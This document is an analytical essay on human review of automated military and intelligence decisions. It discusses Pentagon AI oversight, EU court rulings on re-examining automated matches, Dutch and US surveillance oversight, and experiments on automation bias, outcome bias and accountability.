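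Ten projects out of 378 can't show how common these problems are. The GAO did not choose them at random, and even in a random sample, three answers in ten would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. Officials were describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage, when "don't know" may be an honest answer. The published results don't match answers to projects, so the three with uncertain monitoring could be targeting tools or something much less dangerous. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, noted that the tenets came in a memo and were not rules.

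However, the directive gives that guidance more force for weapons. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be consistent with the plan of 64 tasks, and the officials who approve an autonomous weapon must verify that its AI will be. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department had not completed 29 of those tasks, or 45 per cent, as of April 2026.

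The division in charge of the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and officials told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Its working council, which is supposed to help different parts of the department share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the ten components said they had problems during that period that a joint discussion could have eased. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* mentions inconsistent interpretations of the guidance as one kind of problem the council exists to resolve. Because the standard of "appropriate" is so open, two offices that never consult each other could easily approve very different levels of human judgement.

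The reorganisation also changed the reporting line of the chief digital and AI officer, whose office includes the division and, under the directive, monitors and evaluates AI in autonomous weapons. Until August 2025 the officer reported to the deputy secretary of defence. He now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. The auditors did not claim that this change had distorted any review, but an office has less freedom to criticise a weapon when the official above its head helped approve it.

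The GAO recommended writing a formal charter for the council and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Hegseth had said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

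## Rules for human review of automated intelligence decisions

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not apply to software that selects a phone number for surveillance, flags a traveller at an airport or proposes a name for a list of suspects. These are automated intelligence decisions, meaning outputs that change how an agency treats someone, or will unless a person intervenes. The rules for them come from surveillance law, privacy law and government policy on AI. European Union law is stricter in one respect than the law of war or any general American rule, because the EU's highest court requires a person to re-examine each positive match before the authorities act against anyone.

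### Approving a programme and reviewing one match

Suppose an airline sends the authorities its booking data for a flight to Brussels. Software compares the passengers with criteria such as an unusual route and a ticket bought in cash the day before, and flags a nurse who is flying to her father's funeral. By then, a parliament has allowed the authorities to collect the data, a judge or commission may have approved the programme, and officials have chosen the criteria. These are all forms of advance authorisation, given by people who knew nothing about the nurse. Human review of the match starts when an officer opens her record and looks for an innocent explanation.

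If the police question a traveler only after a human reviewer has checked the result of an automated scan of her booking, the decision to question her has had pre-decision review. The scan itself has not, because it searched her booking before anyone looked at it.

Even careful approval of a programme gives little assurance that any single match is correct. Suppose software scans a million passengers, ten of whom are dangerous, and flags all ten along with one in every 200 of the others. A judge could truthfully be told that it classifies 99.5 per cent of passengers correctly, yet about 5,000 of the 5,010 people it flags would be innocent. The judge might still be right to approve the programme if an officer then examines each flag. If the police act on every flag instead, they will act against 500 innocent people for each dangerous one.

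### The European duty to re-examine a match

In Opinion 1/15, issued in 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement to send airline booking data to Canada in its existing form. The court accepted automated analysis in principle, but required specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria that would point to people under reasonable suspicion. It also required individual re-examination "by non-automated means" of any positive result before the authorities took a measure that harmed the passenger. The court required this review because the software applies preset criteria to unverified data, so some of its matches are bound to be wrong.

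In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court applied this rule to intelligence work. French law could require telecoms companies to run automated analysis on their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The court allowed such analysis only while a state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time. A court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to review the decision to use it. A person must re-examine any match before the authorities take action that adversely affects the individual, and they may not base that action solely and decisively on the software's output.

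The court's example of such a measure was the real-time collection of a person's traffic and location data, which involves no arrest and which the person may never find out about. An official must therefore re-examine the match from the scan of everybody's data before the state starts tracking that person. Real-time collection also needs prior approval from a court or independent body, except in urgent cases, when the review must follow quickly.

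*Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned the EU's own law on airline passengers, which already required individual review of matches. The court upheld the law but read it narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 human review found the match to be wrong for at least five out of six people the software identified. This is unusually good evidence that review before a decision can catch the software's errors, because officers who simply approved every match would not have found them. But it doesn't show what share of the errors they caught, since some of the people they passed on to the police may also have been innocent, and nobody re-examined the passengers the software had not flagged.

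The 2022 judgment also gives the fullest description of what the reviewer must be able to do. States have to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that two officers would treat the nurse alike and neither would discriminate. Reviewers must keep records that let someone else check whether they acted lawfully. If the officer and the software disagree, the authorities should prefer the officer's conclusion.

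The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention. If nobody can tell why a program flagged the nurse, the officer can't check the reason for the match, and she can't effectively challenge the result in court. The judgment doesn't settle how much explanation is enough or how many matches an officer may handle in a day, so an agency could follow the procedure and still give him only thirty seconds for each passenger.

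These rulings don't cover all intelligence work, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. The court could rule on the French scheme because the scheme imposed duties on telecoms companies, and EU law regulates how those companies handle data. EU privacy law generally doesn't apply if an agency taps a cable with its own equipment and demands nothing of a company. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies in that case, and it also binds countries outside the EU, such as Britain.

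### Approval beforehand and review afterwards in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's bulk interception of communications in *Big Brother Watch* (2021). It divided the process into four stages: an agency intercepts and briefly stores large volumes of communications, applies search terms known as selectors, has analysts examine the matches, and then keeps, uses or shares the results. The court held that the intrusion on privacy grows with each stage, so safeguards have to cover the whole process. Interception must be authorised by an independent body at the outset, supervised while it runs, and open to independent review afterwards.

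British law failed this test because a minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants, and applications did not have to describe the categories of selector. The law also did not require prior internal authorisation for selectors, such as email addresses, linked to a particular person. The court did not require a judge to approve every selector, since an agency may use many thousands and change them often. For selectors linked to an individual, it accepted a check inside the agency, provided that someone verified the justification separately and objectively.

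The judges thought well of Britain's later safeguards. An independent commissioner inspected the system, and a tribunal heard complaints even from people who could not prove that anyone had spied on them. The court still found that these safeguards did not make up for the missing approvals, so the judgment is direct authority against replacing prior approval with later review. It is weaker authority on automated matches, because the court assumed that analysts would read what the selectors produced and did not have to decide what the law requires if software does that reading. The court was also not judging current British law, since Parliament had passed a statute in 2016 that gave judges a role in approving warrants.

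### The Dutch move from approval to supervision

The Netherlands later moved some of its review from before an operation to during and after it, and did so openly. Since 2018, a committee called the TIB has checked a minister's permission for intrusive powers such as hacking before the intelligence services use them. If the TIB finds the permission unlawful, the operation can't go ahead. A second body, the CTIVD, investigates how the services use their powers, but under the earlier law its findings on lawfulness mostly did not bind the minister.

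A temporary four-year act, in force from 1 July 2024, changed this balance for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. The government argued that prior approval was too slow and too rigid against state hackers, who move from server to server. The services had to describe an operation to the TIB in advance, although they could not predict its course, and they might need a new request if the hackers moved. Under the act, the services can add devices to an operation against an approved hacking group without returning to the TIB each time. The act also left the technical risks of a hack mainly to supervision by the CTIVD.

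In exchange, the CTIVD gained the authority to order the services to stop using a power and to destroy the data they had obtained with it. The minister can appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. This makes the new arrangement much stronger than an ordinary post-hoc review, which can only lead to recommendations. It is weaker than a veto window because the services don't have to wait for the CTIVD to decide, so an operation continues until the CTIVD has noticed a problem and decided to act.

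Suppose hackers move to a rented server that a dozen small firms also use. Under the old system, the TIB could have asked how the service would keep out of the firms' files before the service broke in. Now the service can follow the hackers within hours. If the CTIVD objects a week later, it can end the intrusion and have the data destroyed, but someone may already have read the files.

Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 over the bill. He argued that it would remove much of the technical scrutiny before an operation and leave his role with little substance. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom also objected to weakening prior control. Capacity is a further difficulty, because refusing an operation takes the TIB no more work than approving it, whereas the CTIVD has to follow a live operation closely enough to know when to stop it. The government reasonably answered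 part of this criticism by arguing that the TIB can only judge a prediction before a hack, while the CTIVD sees what the service actually did.

The government's argument is persuasive when a server may be gone by the next day, as is the argument for automatic fire against an incoming missile. Judging the results would require knowing how many devices the services added without new approval, how many of those intrusions the CTIVD stopped, and how long each had run by then, but no published evaluation appears to provide these figures. The act also covers operations that people plan, so even good results would not show how well supervisors detect software errors.

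### Searches for Americans in Section 702 data

Error figures are available for American surveillance under Section 702, unlike in the Dutch case. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) explains how the approvals work. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the programme's purposes and procedures, and a special court reviews them along with each agency's record of compliance. The agencies then choose individual targets without needing the court to approve each one.

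When a target writes to an American, the agency collects the American's messages too. FBI staff can later search the data for that American by name, phone number or email address. A staff member chooses the name, so these searches aren't automated decisions. They are still useful evidence on the timing of review, because the same search now gets one review before it runs and two audits afterwards.

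The FBI needed human review both before and after its searches. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that government lawyers began to find a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which one action runs a long list of search terms, so a single mistake could produce many violations. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that FBI analysts had improperly searched for information related to the January 2021 Capitol riot and the racial justice protests of 2020. Later review uncovered these problems. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Constitution.

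Reviewers kept finding violations for years after that ruling, although the FBI began requiring written justifications in 2019. In 2021 and 2022 it added prior approval for certain sensitive searches, changed its software and improved its training. A 2024 statute required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American beforehand, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. The FBI at first went further and let only lawyers approve these searches.

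FBI compliance with the rules for Section 702 searches has improved a great deal. HSToday reported the FBI's announcement that 96 per cent of searches complied after the 2021–22 reforms, "a 14% improvement" on an earlier audit. This implies an earlier rate of 82 or 84 per cent, depending on how the FBI calculated the improvement. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) gives the inspector general's figure of 98.6 per cent for searches concerning Americans after the 2024 statute. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives the rate as 98.9 per cent.

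Prior approval probably contributed to these gains, but the FBI had reached 96 per cent compliance before the law required approval for every search, and it had also changed its software, training and penalties. The later rise to 98.6 per cent also doesn't measure how many bad searches the approvers stopped. Auditors examine only searches that people ran, so the remaining 1.4 per cent broke the rules despite having gone through the approval system. Without a count of refusals, nobody can calculate the share of errors that approval catches. According to the inspector general, most of the remaining violations were administrative, such as typing errors, and a lawyer checking the reason for a search could easily miss a wrong digit in a phone number.

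The number of searches has fallen even faster than the error rate. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff, who published their findings without a vote by a full board, counted 57,094 searches for Americans in 2023 and 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 87 per cent. At 98.6 per cent compliance, about 100 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules. Some of the searches no longer made were presumably unnecessary. But the staff also reported concerns about paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for a mistake, and FBI witnesses told the inspector general they worried about missing threats. Reviewing searches afterwards does not delay them, but the prospect of audits and punishment can still deter useful work.

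The compliance figures may also leave out some searches. In March 2026 the surveillance court issued a ruling that the government has not released. Press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describe software filters that let analysts narrow a larger set of results to one American's messages without the required approval, justification or record. The court reportedly held that this counted as a search for that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy article, argues that searches made this way were neither audited nor included in the annual count.

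If these accounts are right, the 98.9 per cent figure covers only the searches that the system recorded as searches. A design choice about a filter would have removed review both before and after a search, even if nobody knowingly broke a rule. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, and no outcome was public as of late October.

The Justice Department's inspector general found that the office that carries out the FBI's internal audits had consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025, the office's staff learned that the FBI would fold it into another division. The inspector general therefore wanted the department's lawyers to keep reviewing every search for an American as well. After only one year under the 2024 statute, the inspector general would not conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

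Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* that collection has continued because the statute lets existing court certifications run their course. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the certifications run until 17 March 2027, and in November Congress still hadn't agreed on a renewal. A version that the House passed in April would strengthen review both before and after searches for Americans. FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, would have to approve these searches, and the office of the director of national intelligence would review all of them monthly. None of these safeguards covers searches for foreigners, who are the programme's intended targets.

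### The 2024 framework and its replacement

The rules described so far focus on particular kinds of data, but the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national security generally. It was US policy from October 2024 until June 2026. It prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. Agencies could not issue intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning the reader. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimate.

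Software that classified someone as a known or suspected terrorist counted as "high-impact" if the result could affect that person's liberty, job or right to enter the country. For such uses, the framework required agencies to assess the risks, test the software under realistic conditions, train its operators and guard against automation bias. Agencies also had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight of AI-based decisions or actions", with clear accountability and a process for referring decisions to senior officials.

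The framework set serious requirements for systems but loose ones for individual matches. Its use of "and/or" meant an agency could choose to oversee the software instead of considering each person, and it left "appropriate" undefined, as Directive 3000.09 does. The "periodic human reviews" it required examined changes in the system's context and risks, so they resembled an audit. An agency that never re-examined the nurse's match could have argued that it complied with the framework, but under the European rulings it could not have acted against her.

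The framework gave the government's own staff more protection. If AI contributed to a decision to dismiss someone or refuse a security clearance, the agency had to tell that person, as far as law and policy allowed, and offer human consideration of an appeal where practicable. People classified as suspected terrorists had no equivalent right. Secrecy is a reason not to notify a suspect during an investigation, but a second person inside the agency could examine the match without alerting the suspect.

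NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that ordered the update on weapons, rescinded the parent memorandum of 2024 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old policy outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group unrelated to the ethnographers' organisation with the same acronym, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework. It also pointed out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although constitutional protections extend to others in the country.

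Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change between the 2024 policy and the new memo. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both stress the memo's accountability pillar, and Horowitz is right that the earlier policy valued accountability too. But the 2024 policy listed steps an official must take before the software affects anyone, while the new one names who is accountable for the result, which helps mainly after someone discovers that something has gone wrong.

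The memorandum ordered the Office of Management and Budget and a committee on national security systems to issue a replacement governance policy by 3 September 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. The policy should be as consistent as possible, "to the extent appropriate", with the rules for civilian agencies, which require human oversight of high-impact AI and a way for affected people to seek human review and appeal. It could therefore give a flagged traveller more protection than the 2024 framework did, or it could omit the appeal as inappropriate for secret work.

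### Homeland Security's ban on sole reliance

The Department of Homeland Security, which screens travellers and runs its own intelligence units, has a separate directive on AI. FedScoop reported that the January 2025 version bars staff from using AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions, or for denying government benefits. MeriTalk reports that a 2026 revision keeps the ban and adds that using AI for support work, such as translation or transcription, doesn't count as sole reliance.

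The ban on using automated output as the "sole basis" for a decision sets no minimum for what the officer must contribute, so he might satisfy it by glancing at the nurse's flag and adding that she looked nervous. The European rule, by contrast, requires him to re-examine the match itself. The exception for translation is understandable, since staff could hardly work without such tools, but a mistranslated message can look like evidence that justifies a search, and the officer's own reason for acting would then rest on the translation error.

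The revision also changed when human oversight is required. The earlier version required it for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The new version requires it when a use is "high-impact", meaning the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Agencies have some freedom in applying that test. FedScoop found that Homeland Security had presumed some uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not, usually because the software only supported a decision. But if a person follows the software's advice almost every time, its output is arguably a principal basis for the decision.

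A new clause in the Department of Homeland Security's directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. The officer has to consult colleagues and document the reasons, and can't override a statute, a regulation or governmentwide policy. Under the 2024 framework, waivers covered only the risk management practices, lasted a year at most unless renewed, and had to appear in a published annual count. The new clause is broader because it also covers the ban on relying solely on AI, so the officer could in principle let software alone determine a civil penalty if no other rule forbade it. Arrests and searches would be harder to hand over to software, since they must meet constitutional requirements whatever the directive permits.

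## What experiments show about people who review before and after a decision

A rule that someone must approve a strike or re-examine a match protects people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Psychologists have used flight simulators, mock drone control rooms and online surveys to test how often people notice. An ideal experiment would show the same automated decisions to two similar groups of reviewers, one before the decisions took effect and the other afterwards, and compare how many errors each group caught. The studies closest to military work don't make that comparison. Most examine how people respond to a machine's advice before deciding. An older body of research examines how people judge decisions whose results they already know.

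The studies also differ in whose decision is reviewed. In most of the recent experiments with AI advisers, participants answered a question, received the AI's advice and could then change their answer, so they were reviewing their own judgement. An analyst who approves targets instead reviews the software's proposal, and an officer who opens the file the next morning reviews somebody else's decision.

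Researchers usually measure automation bias by counting two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the analyst would if she approved an attack on a lorry full of pipes because of its label. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as the analyst would if she overlooked a launcher under a tarpaulin because the software hadn't flagged it. In algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are. The recent military experiments measured only errors of commission, so they can't show how often reviewers would miss what the software missed.

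### Following a robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people would follow worthless advice from a machine. They presented the task as a drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

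The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with a university sample who met the robot in person or as a life-sized projection, and once with a larger sample online.

| | University sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
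| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the rounds where the robot disagreed with them, the online participants did worse than chance, even though the robot had warned them that it could make mistakes. A humanlike appearance made little difference. Participants changed 67.9 per cent of their answers when the humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when the disagreement came as text from a plain machine. They were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they seem to have taken the simulated killing seriously.

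Deferring to the robot was less foolish than these figures suggest. Participants who deferred felt only about half sure of their first answer, and they had no image to check and no way of learning whether the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Someone in that position loses little by following an adviser she believes to be competent. Their mistake was believing that the robot was competent without evidence. Online participants rated the robots' ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had not seen how well either performed. In the university sample, those who changed their answers were no more confident afterwards than before, which suggests that many deferred without being persuaded.

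Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. The analyst watching the lorry can enlarge the picture or send the drone round again, while their participants had only a fading memory. The experiment therefore applies best to a reviewer who has nothing left to check, such as an analyst who sees a label and a score but not the underlying footage. That analyst would at least need to know how often the software is right.

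### Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants could check their answers using a guide to wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the researchers randomly varied whether it was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

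Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. How often they deferred to the AI depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about a technology trust it too much and those who know more recognise its limits.

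The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. Its upper end also rests on few people. Only 25 participants answered both of the survey's AI questions correctly, although the measure of background also included familiarity and experience. If the pattern holds, a short introductory course might leave analysts more inclined to accept the software's output than no course would. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how a course would affect anyone.

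Three years later, some of the same researchers gave the test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the guide was enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those rates include trials in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. In an analysis limited to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

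The cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92 per cent of the AI's mistakes. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then made the same mistake, she kept her wrong answer. The researchers didn't count this as automation bias because she hadn't switched her answer. In a targeting cell, that shared mistake would lead to a wrongful strike.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably contributed to the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups also differed in skill. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have no good reason to stand by their answers. Adjusting for practice scores only partly solves this problem. The cadets also took the test in 2025 rather than 2022, attended a single American institution,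 and had volunteered from a class of 529 in return for a small course bonus. Comparing cadets before and after their AI training would be more informative.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though it was wrong as often as the untested one. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a false label. If an army's analysts respond to such labels, inflated test results will harm it, though honest ones will help.

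The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet their total for the cadets is 516 trials, and the 236 cadets should have had only about 524 easy trials with AI advice altogether. If the total includes trials in which the AI agreed, a cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

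In all these experiments the adviser was wrong about half the time. Software in service should be wrong far less often, but that doesn't necessarily make people better at reviewing it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 95 correct labels in a row may check the next one less closely than one who has just seen the software fail.

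### Approving a plan or vetoing it

Aviation researchers have studied arrangements closer to those in targeting, in which the machine proposes first. They call pre-decision review "management by consent" and the veto window "management by exception".

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation proposed to carry it out in an unsuitable way. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, particularly under time pressure, and so approved bad plans. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. A targeting analyst could make the same kind of mistake if she approved a strike on one lorry without realising that the system would also attack a second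 vehicle parked beside it.

In 2002 Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared approval with a veto. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked manually, by approving the system's proposals, or by vetoing them. One group had a decision aid that was always right and the other had one that was right 95 per cent of the time, but participants didn't know which they had. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both the veto and manual control. Workload, trust and awareness of the situation also depended on the number of drones and the aid's accuracy, so the result doesn't mean approval is always easier or safer. With so few participants in each group, one unusually careful person could have had a large effect.

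In another simulation, one operator managed four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy a set of targets in limited time. The version that gave the operator a veto scored best on several measures of performance, but its drones also mistakenly destroyed friendly targets most often.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, found a difficulty specific to the veto. They asked air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers to work through incidents in a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would step in only for exceptions. A controller who intervened early would have little evidence to justify overruling the aircraft. If she waited for better evidence, she might have too little time left to fix the problem. The system was imagined, and practitioners might have learned to avoid the dilemma once they had worked with it. The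 analyst with a thirty-second countdown faces a milder version, because if she cancels early she only loses a lorry that she may be able to find again. The dilemma would be worse on a ship, where cancelling a correct engagement could let a missile through.

### Asking for the person's own judgement first

One possible remedy for automation bias is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and related methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to improve the nutrition of meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these methods reduced but did not eliminate acceptance of wrong advice, compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective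 designs least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Users' complaints are therefore a poor reason for an army to drop such a design, though it should expect staff to look for ways round it.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI tool. Some saw the AI's output at the start, and others saw it only after recording a provisional reading. Those who read the X-ray first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, which removes one common objection to the method. But when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to a reading.

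Reading first made the radiologists more independent of the AI without clearly making them better at spotting its mistakes. In targeting, such independence could do harm. Suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, and that judging first raises the rejection rate equally for right and wrong nominations. The army then loses nine more correct targets for every extra wrongful strike it prevents, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is more than nine times as bad as a missed target. Many people would say it is when the target is a lorry on a farm, but fewer would when it is a missile launcher aimed at a city. If judging first raises the rejection rate more for wrong nominations than for right ones, the ratio needed is lower. An army would have to measure this on its own staff.

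Recording a first judgement is not enough to protect it from later advice. Holbrook and colleagues made every participant answer before hearing the robot's advice, and participants still changed most of the answers it disagreed with. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped a little or not at all. A reviewer probably needs both a record of her first judgement and evidence she can return to.

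Some targeting judgements have no correct answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Robots in the moral loop*, with 62 American military cadets who had worked for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would result in about four million.

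After the 62 cadets made their first choice, an assistant, either a robot or a human, advised them to minimise total deaths, and 30 changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice. The first round of advice changed the answers of 49 per cent of the cadets advised by the robot and 48 per cent of those advised by the human.

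No control group of cadets answered the question three times without advice, so some of the change in answers may have come from thinking again or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The exercise was also a written dilemma with invented casualties. Still, a commander weighing civilian harm against military advantage makes this sort of judgement, and the cadets' answers depended heavily on which consideration they had heard last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together. In a targeting system, that would mean showing the expected civilian harm on the same screen as the target's value before anyone recommends a strike.

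### Judging a decision when its result is known

A reviewer who works after the event knows how things turned out, unlike the analyst at 3.12. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed how this knowledge distorts judgement. In one of their cases, a man of 55 with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Students read the case with different endings and rated the quality of the decision. They rated it lower when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in each version.

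The students had all the relevant information the doctor had, so they could learn nothing more about the quality of his thinking from the outcome. Those the researchers asked generally agreed that outcomes shouldn't count. The same bias appeared in ratings of the decision-maker's competence and in people's willingness to let that person decide for them. The students were judging strangers, so being independent of the decision-maker doesn't protect a reviewer from this error.

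Suppose two analysts each approve an attack on a lorry after a two-second glance at equally blurred images. One lorry turns out to hold rockets and the other irrigation pipes. Both analysts were careless, but Baron and Hershey's findings suggest that a reviewing officer would probably be much harder on the one whose lorry held pipes. If the army opens inquiries only when something goes wrong, the officer may never see the other analyst's file, and analysts who have been lucky so far will remain careless.

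A bad outcome is still a good reason to investigate more closely. Unlike the students, a strike investigator doesn't start with everything the analyst knew, so if he discovers pipes, he should ask whether earlier footage showed them. The danger is that he treats the pipes as proof that the analyst should have seen them. One possible safeguard is to have a reviewer assess the file up to the moment of approval and record his view before he learns the result. Someone else could examine the outcome to find out what went wrong with the software. Separating the two reviews would also make it easier to apply the law of war's standard, which judges commanders by the information reasonably available when they decided.

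### Knowing beforehand that someone will ask why

People who review their own decisions have a different weakness. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) asked students for their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some students expected to justify their views to someone else, while others were anonymous. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

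Students who had not yet taken a position, and who expected to explain themselves to a person whose views they didn't know, considered more sides of the question and anticipated objections. The researchers called this "pre-emptive self-criticism". Students who expected to explain themselves but had already taken a position produced more one-sided reasons for it, which the researchers called "defensive bolstering". Students who knew the other person's politics and had not yet taken a position tended to shift their stated views toward that person's.

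The experiment varied whether people committed themselves before or after being asked for their thoughts. Nobody reviewed a decision that had taken effect, so the result does not show that accountability works only if the review comes before the decision. An analyst who knows when she starts work that auditors will read her reasons next week is accountable before she commits herself, even though the review comes afterwards. An analyst who first hears of an inquiry after the lorry has burned is in the position that produced bolstering. An announced audit could therefore improve approvals that the auditors never examine, as long as analysts believe that any case might be chosen.

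Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock's review of the wider research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people thought most self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and whose questions they considered legitimate. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, and about how people had reached a decision rather than how it turned out. An auditor from outside the unit who samples approvals at random could meet these conditions. An analyst who instead answers to a commander known to want more targets will probably move towards the commander's view. Punishing only the approvals that end badly would make matters worse by rewarding luck.

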